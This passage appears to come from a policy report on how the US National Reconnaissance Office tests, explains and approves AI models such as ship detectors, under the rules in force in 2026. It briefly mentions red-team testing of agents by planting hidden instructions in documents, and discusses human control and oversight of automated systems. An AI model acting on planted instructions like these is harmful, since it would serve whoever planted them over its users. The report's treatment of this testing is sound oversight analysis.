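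A neural network that fuses data from several sensors is harder to explain because it mixes the data internally. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to separate the contributions of cameras, radar and lidar in self-driving cars. Like the missing-sensor tests by Zhang and colleagues, this method can show an analyst that an answer apparently confirmed by two sensors rests mostly on one.

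An input can contribute to a model's output without improving it. In *Now We Know?* (2026), the best score for one model's flood maps was 0.910 with optical images alone and 0.896 with radar added. A model's design also affects how much weight each input gets. In *A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026), two ways of fusing brain scans with clinical data gave different weight to the same clinical facts. Even if each explanation were faithful to its own model, a doctor would still not know which facts really mattered. An analyst with two fusion models would face the same difficulty.

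Neither side's standard is enough on its own for fusion. The NRO would need as much ground truth as it can get from staged scenes and later confirmation, plus data tracing and faithfulness checks for the cases it can't confirm.

### What more GPUs can contribute

Many explanation methods run a model repeatedly, so extra GPUs make them practical at a larger scale. At the speeds Klotz and colleagues measured, explaining 400,000 small images would take one GPU about 13 hours with Grad-CAM and 133 days with LIME. A hundred GPUs could finish the LIME run in less than a day and a half. But those images were only 120 pixels on a side, and a satellite image 12,000 pixels on a side is as large as 10,000 of them. The NRO would probably have to limit the slower methods to important detections.

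The number of model runs needed for exact Shapley values grows even faster. Two parts require four runs and 20 parts require more than a million, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. More GPUs allow a larger sample, which gives a steadier estimate, and more controls, such as networks trained without the background. Each sparse autoencoder that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on one GPU, and a proper comparison needs several, including random ones.

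Grad-CAM and sparse autoencoders require access to a model's internals, which computing power alone does not provide. If a company lets the NRO see only its model's outputs, testers are limited to methods such as occlusion and LIME. The NRO could ask for the weights in its contracts. It also can't use more GPUs to determine which faithfulness check suits a particular use or whether analysts will notice a bad explanation. Those questions require experiments with analysts, whose time is already short.

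## Who approves a model and who checks the agency

After the tests and explanations, an official has to decide whether a model is good enough to use, and the evidence will rarely be complete. A ship detector might do well on every staged scene and still rely partly on the pier to identify ships. The official has to weigh that flaw against analysts' immediate need for the detections. The rules for US intelligence agencies leave this decision largely to the agency that wants to use the model, and several of those rules changed in 2026.

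### The AI strategy and the remark about people in the loop

The NRO released an AI strategy on 4 December 2025. *NRO deputy* (Mesch, 2025) reports that the agency plans to use AI "rapidly and responsibly" in all its mission areas. The public version of the strategy sets no score a model must reach and names no official who approves models, so outsiders cannot use it to judge whether the NRO approved a model too early.

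Povak, the deputy director, had spoken the day before at the Mitchell Institute, which studies air and space power. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said that the time for "people in the loop, on the loop, doing manual processes" had passed. In Mesch's headline, the days of humans in the loop "are over". Taken literally, Povak's statement rules out both people in the loop, who approve each action before it happens, and people on the loop, who watch an automated system and can step in.

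He probably meant something narrower. He was discussing ground systems, where the NRO has automated parts of satellite command and control, responses to anomalies, and orchestration (scheduling satellites for particular tasks). He attributed this to growth in data, vehicles and customers. His quoted remarks don't mention intelligence reports or weapons. A wrong automatic response could still do serious damage, such as shutting down a healthy satellite during a crisis. The NRO left the remark out of its own account of the talk.

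At 400,000 collections a year, five people a day working eight hours each could approve every collection if each approval took two minutes. (Povak gave a much lower total, about 160,000 since the first launch, so he and Adkins probably counted different things.) Speed is a bigger obstacle than volume. Povak said that the time from collection to distribution had fallen from hours to less than ten minutes and should shrink to seconds in the coming years. A two-minute check could fit into a nine-minute delivery but would be impossible if delivery took ten seconds.

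Five months later, Scolese told the GEOINT Symposium that the NRO was not trying to replace humans with machines, because that "doesn't add value to our mission". He wanted AI to take over tedious work, and he invited people to apply for jobs. This doesn't contradict Povak, because Scolese was talking about the workforce and Povak about steps in a process. An agency can hire hundreds of data scientists and still let a satellite take its next action without human approval. Neither man said who can stop an automated system that goes wrong. Testers would need to know, because they should also check whether that person notices the problem in time.

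### Which rules apply in December 2026

The NRO belongs to both the intelligence community and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, so it follows two sets of rules. The main document on the intelligence side used to be National Security Memorandum 25, from October 2024. The memorandum established frameworks for governing AI and using it responsibly, according to the summary in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). A companion framework restricted some uses of AI and set minimum risk-management practices.

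President Trump cancelled the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum requires AI in national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllable" means people can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. The memorandum also calls for testing, evaluation, validation and verification, but leaves the methods to later documents.

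Two of those documents matter most for the NRO. A policy on governing AI in national security systems was due within 90 days, on 3 September. The Committee on National Security Systems, whose structure the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets out, had to write it with the White House budget office. Standard test methods were due within 120 days, on 3 October, from the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence. (This is separate from the NSA's part in the government's voluntary testing of commercial models.)

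It is unclear whether officials met either deadline. The test methods go to two senior White House officials for review, and the memorandum provides for publication only "where appropriate". The memorandum also has a classified annex. The most detailed rules on how the NRO must test its models could therefore exist without the public seeing them.

One clause requires that no company be able to disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Its stated purpose is to protect troops, but it should also help testers. If a company could update a model without telling the NRO, earlier test scores would apply to a version the agency no longer had.

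Outside experts disagree about the memorandum. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as signs of a more cautious approach. For model testing, much depends on the replacement documents. Until they take effect, agencies have general duties instead of the minimum practices they had before.

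### Whether the intelligence directive survives

The most detailed public rules on approving models are in *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, issued this directive on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration.

Directive 505 is probably still in force. Its legal authority comes from acts of Congress and an older executive order, and the Trump administration made technical amendments to it rather than withdrawing it. The June 2026 memorandum directs agency heads to update their existing policies once new guidance appears, which would make little sense if those policies had all lapsed. ODNI's official list includes the directive. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps an independent list that marks withdrawn directives, and it does not mark this one, though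 neither list shows whether the directive's status has changed since June.

There is a reasonable argument on the other side, because the directive describes itself as advancing the goals of the 2024 memorandum, so a lawyer could count it as "associated guidance". Even if the directive is still in force, it has gaps. It requires agencies to assess the impact of their AI and to follow the use restrictions and minimum practices in the 2024 framework, which no longer applies. In March 2026, ODNI was drafting a new policy framework and standards to speed up the adoption of AI, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

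A presidential memorandum can't cancel a law, so the requirements that Congress has passed are harder to undo. They are in the U.S. Code's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, which Congress expanded in December 2023 and again on 18 December 2025. The law ties the director's AI policies to the intelligence community's ethics principles or whatever replaces them. Those principles appear on a public page, *AI Ethics*, alongside the cancelled 2024 framework and interim guidance on acquiring and using foundation models.

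### One ship detector, from trial to service

Suppose a company offers the NRO a new ship detector. The NRO has not published its own procedure, so this example follows Directive 505 and the law. The directive does not apply while staff are only trying the detector to decide whether to buy it, as long as nobody uses it in operations. This exception may cover many of the industry models that staff try on the Ultra Dense Environment.

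Since December 2025, the law has required the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set standards for secure computing environments in which agencies can test models before acquiring them. The NRO's cluster seems to be such an environment, but the agency has not said whether the cluster has to meet those standards.

The same officer must set testing standards in proportion to risk. The standards must include benchmarks and methods for common uses, such as machine translation, object detection and object recognition. The ship detector clearly qualifies as object detection. The law's examples don't include satellite tasking, data fusion or AI agents, though the list is not exhaustive. The law sets no deadline for the standards.

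Directive 505 requires the NRO to have a process for evaluating and approving the detector for service, and for making sure it suits the particular use. Approval for open sea therefore wouldn't automatically cover crowded harbours. The NRO's chief AI officer oversees the detector until it leaves service. However, the directive doesn't require that officer to sign the approval, so the decision could fall to a programme manager who badly needs the detector to work.

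The NRO must then enter the detector in a register that other intelligence agencies can search, or in a separate one if the entry is too sensitive. It must also track the detector's performance and keep testing for unexpected changes, which is how it would catch drift, but it can choose how often to test. The directive also requires regular audits, which the NRO carries out itself, and its own staff must be able to review and verify the results.

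If the NRO expects a change to its AI that could seriously harm another agency's work, it must give at least 30 days' notice through the community's chief AI officer. For example, a new version of the detector might stop reporting small boats that NGA analysts were counting. If a change is unexpected, the NRO must give notice as soon as practicable. These rules protect other agencies only if someone notices the effect, and a developer who raises the confidence threshold to reduce false alarms may not realise that anyone depended on the weaker detections.

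The law also requires minimum guidelines for tracking which other systems a retrained model affects. This tracking matters for fusion because a model that uses the ship detector's output may need retesting whenever the detector changes.

The directive's rules on human control are fairly general. Staff remain accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and must be able to challenge and reject its findings "when appropriate". People who receive data that AI produced or substantially influenced should be told, for instance by a watermark, unless secrecy prevents it. An analyst who sees an image can reject a false ship detection, but cannot catch a missed ship if the software has discarded the image as empty.

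Staff need advance approval from the NRO's chief AI officer to test the agency's AI with malicious techniques, such as planting hidden instructions in a document for an agent to read. Requiring approval is sensible for a live system. But the same officer coordinates the agency's adoption of AI, and so may have mixed feelings about the tests most likely to delay it.

The NRO can also waive minimum risk practices. It must report each waiver within three days to the community's chief AI officer, who makes it available to ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer. Both officers may learn of a waiver only after it is issued, so their review may come too late to prevent the first use.

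### Pentagon rules on software and weapons

A new military instruction on software took effect on 8 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, it covers national security systems across the department and calls for developers to plan testing early and link operational evaluations to the automated process that builds and releases software.

The instruction treats code written by AI as unverified. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models, versions and important data sets they used to write or test software.

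These rules could affect the NRO's use of AI to write test procedures from requirements documents. AI-written automated tests must go through much the same review as tests written by people, which lets a reviewer check whether the AI misread a requirement. Generative AI tools that handle non-public material must run on the department's own systems, so staff can't paste non-public requirements into an outside chatbot. However, the instruction has exemptions and special handling rules for some intelligence and classified software, so it may not cover all of the NRO's work.

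The June memorandum also ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems by 3 September. The NRO's satellites are not weapons, but the directive could become relevant if fused NRO data guided a weapon to a target that no person had chosen. It is hard to say where such a system would begin, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

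| Rule | Testing | Records | Human control | Waivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 505 (2025) | The agency tests and audits its own AI | Register of models; data tracing as far as practicable | Staff can reject AI findings and stay accountable | Agency can waive minimum practices; report within 3 days |
| Intelligence law, as amended in 2025 | Standards in proportion to risk | Performance goals, papers for auditors, details of synthetic training data | No general requirement for human approval | None for testing |
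| White House memorandum (2026) | Standard methods due 3 October | Reporting rules due 3 September | Agency heads accountable; systems must be controllable | Up to one year, for contracts with companies that breach the policy |
| Pentagon software instruction (2026) | AI-written code gets the same or similar review as other code | Models, versions and data sets used | A person approves critical changes | Some exemptions for intelligence software |

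All four leave most of the testing to the agency that uses the model or to its parent department. The memorandum's standard methods may make different agencies' results easier to compare, but they don't require an independent tester.

### Decisions that belong to other agencies

The NRO may not have the authority to give some approvals. Before Mason's confirmation, Senator Ron Wyden asked him to affirm several limits on the agency's role. In answers published by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Mason accepted that the NGA and the NSA make the collection decisions. Wyden also stated in his question that those agencies are responsible for the legal and policy aspects of what they task, and that the NRO itself requests tasking only for research, development and testing.

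That makes it hard to say who should approve the collection agents Scolese hopes for. An agent that finds a gap in information and sends a satellite to fill it has, in effect, made a collection decision. The NRO could approve the software as reliable, but the NGA or the NSA would presumably have to decide which gaps the agent may pursue and how much it may do without asking. An agent that carries out an existing request more efficiently would be less of a problem.

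Mason also agreed that the NRO does not evaluate, query or analyse the data it collects for intelligence purposes. The NRO may use some of that data for testing, calibration, operations and maintenance of its satellites and ground systems. A model that marks ships in images might count as processing when it runs automatically for an NGA analyst, but as analysis if NRO staff used it to look for a particular ship.

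The limits on keeping data may be a bigger problem for testers. Mason confirmed his understanding that the NRO keeps unevaluated data only until it can send it to the NGA and the NSA, typically within 45 days and at most a couple of months. A 45-day archive that starts in June would have no images of snow, and the Polish building tests showed that a model can do badly when snow cover changes. Testers also couldn't replay a whole year of collections without an older archive. It is unclear from the exchange whether the NRO can keep data longer if it sets the data aside for testing. If it can't, its testers would depend on the NGA for old images as well as for analysts who know what the images show.

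In 2024 the NGA announced a pilot programme to accredit AI models for geospatial intelligence using a standard evaluation. If an NRO ship detector went through the pilot, people outside the NRO would measure how well it worked before more analysts relied on it. The pilot would not cover models that schedule satellites or look for faults in telemetry, because they don't produce geospatial intelligence.

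Getting a model's first approval right matters more when other agencies reuse the model. By 18 December 2026, the intelligence community's chief information officer must identify widely used AI systems that other agencies could adopt with little change. Agencies that use such systems must have policies to promote sharing the systems' code and model weights. Mason called the NRO a "pathfinder" whose proven innovations other agencies can adopt. Directive 505 requires each agency to approve a model for its own use, but a busy agency may be tempted to rely on the NRO's tests, even if its images come from different places.

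### What Congress and inspectors general can check

The law requires the NRO's director to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". Mason promised to do so and agreed that the agency must correct inaccurate information it has given them. He said he knew of nothing the NRO should withhold except material that is "pre-decisional or privileged within the Executive Branch". Test results for a model that officials have not yet approved might well count as pre-decisional. The committees might then learn about poor results only after approval, when cancelling the model would be harder.

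None of the committee's 59 questions to Mason was about how the NRO tests or approves models. Two mentioned AI, and in those the committee asked for his general views and how familiar he was with the agency's work. He answered that nobody had yet briefed him on its specific applications, but that he was eager "to learn and rapidly advance them". The six follow-up questions in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Questions for the Record for Dr. Roger Mason* did not mention AI. Members may have asked more in classified sessions, which would leave no public record.

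Mason's answers on other subjects suggest how he might handle approval. He told the senators that government employees must keep roles that involve discretionary decisions on behalf of the United States, such as managing programmes. He said contractors in other sensitive roles may need closer oversight or the director's explicit approval. By that standard, a contractor could test a model, but a government employee should decide whether to use the model. He also said that programme decisions must rest on technical merit.

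The NRO also has an inspector general, who can audit its programmes and reports to both Congress and the director. An auditor could examine the agency's AI without any new science, by picking 20 models from the register and checking whether each has written performance goals, a record of every test run and a named approver. For a few of them, the auditor could have a second team repeat the tests. These checks would reveal missing records and results that the second team cannot reproduce, but they would not show whether the requirements were right.

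ODNI provides another check from outside the NRO. Under Directive 505, its civil liberties and privacy officer reports to the intelligence director at least once a year on AI oversight. But the law also requires the director to accelerate the adoption of AI. The director, Jay Clayton, has also been in charge of White House AI policy since October 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). An official with both jobs may be slow to publicise a failed test.

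Users of the data can also find faults. Povak said that by December 2025 the NRO had provided data for 81 exercises and other training events with military services and commands, before the new systems were fully operational, and had made changes in response to their feedback. Users are good at noticing late deliveries and obvious false alarms, but they are much less likely to notice a missed launcher unless the exercise's organisers placed it and tell them afterwards.

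### Secret results and self-graded tests

The agency has good reason to keep test results secret. Suppose a detector finds 95% of missile launchers in clear weather and 50% in haze, and the weather is hazy a fifth of the time. If launchers move regardless of the weather, the detector finds 86% of them (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%). An adversary who read the results would move launchers only in haze, raising the share the detector misses from 14% to 50%.

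Publishing only the 86% average would reveal less, but it would be nearly useless for judging the detector. Directive 505 requires officials to consider whether facts that aren't secret individually become secret when combined. It also requires caution with models that could reveal classified data they were given. Their output has to carry the highest classification of that data, unless other classification guidance allows a lower one. A detector trained on the NRO's most sensitive images could therefore produce results that few outside testers have clearance to see.

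The case against letting an agency grade its own models holds even if everyone is honest. Suppose a contract requires a detector to find 90% of ships, and the detector's true rate is 88%. On a test with 200 independent ships, it has about a 23% chance of finding at least 180 and passing. If its developers can test it up to five times, with new ships each time, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 72%. Although each test is fair and the passing score is real, an approver who sees only that score would have no way to know about the failures.

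An outside reviewer with access to all the records could catch this, and so could a separate team inside the NRO if it chose the test and reported every run. Outsiders are more useful when the whole agency wants the same answer. By May 2026, the director had publicly promised faster delivery with AI, and the constellation was growing towards a size that people could not manage without AI. A test team whose budget and promotions depend on the agency's leaders may find it hard to recommend delay.

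The NRO's models could be reviewed independently without publishing anything. The intelligence community already does something similar with cost estimates. Mason used to run the ODNI office that produced independent ones for the NRO's major satellite programmes, and he told the senators that comparing them with the agency's own gave a better-informed view. An equivalent office for AI could hold a secret set of test images, run the NRO's models on them and send the scores to the director and the committees. Any large gap between its scores and the NRO's would be worth investigating. Such an office could work at the national security AI test range that the June memorandum provides for, if Congress funds the range.

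The office would have to withhold its images from developers and replace some regularly. It would also need staff with security clearances who understand satellite images, and such people are scarce. It could start with the models whose mistakes are hardest to notice afterwards, such as those that fuse data for troops in the field.

The NRO could publish more without helping an adversary. It could name the official who approves models, and report each year how many models it tested, how many it rejected and how many waivers it issued. Those numbers wouldn't reveal where to hide a launcher, but they could give Congress a good reason to ask to see the tests, for example if the NRO had tested 60 models and rejected none.
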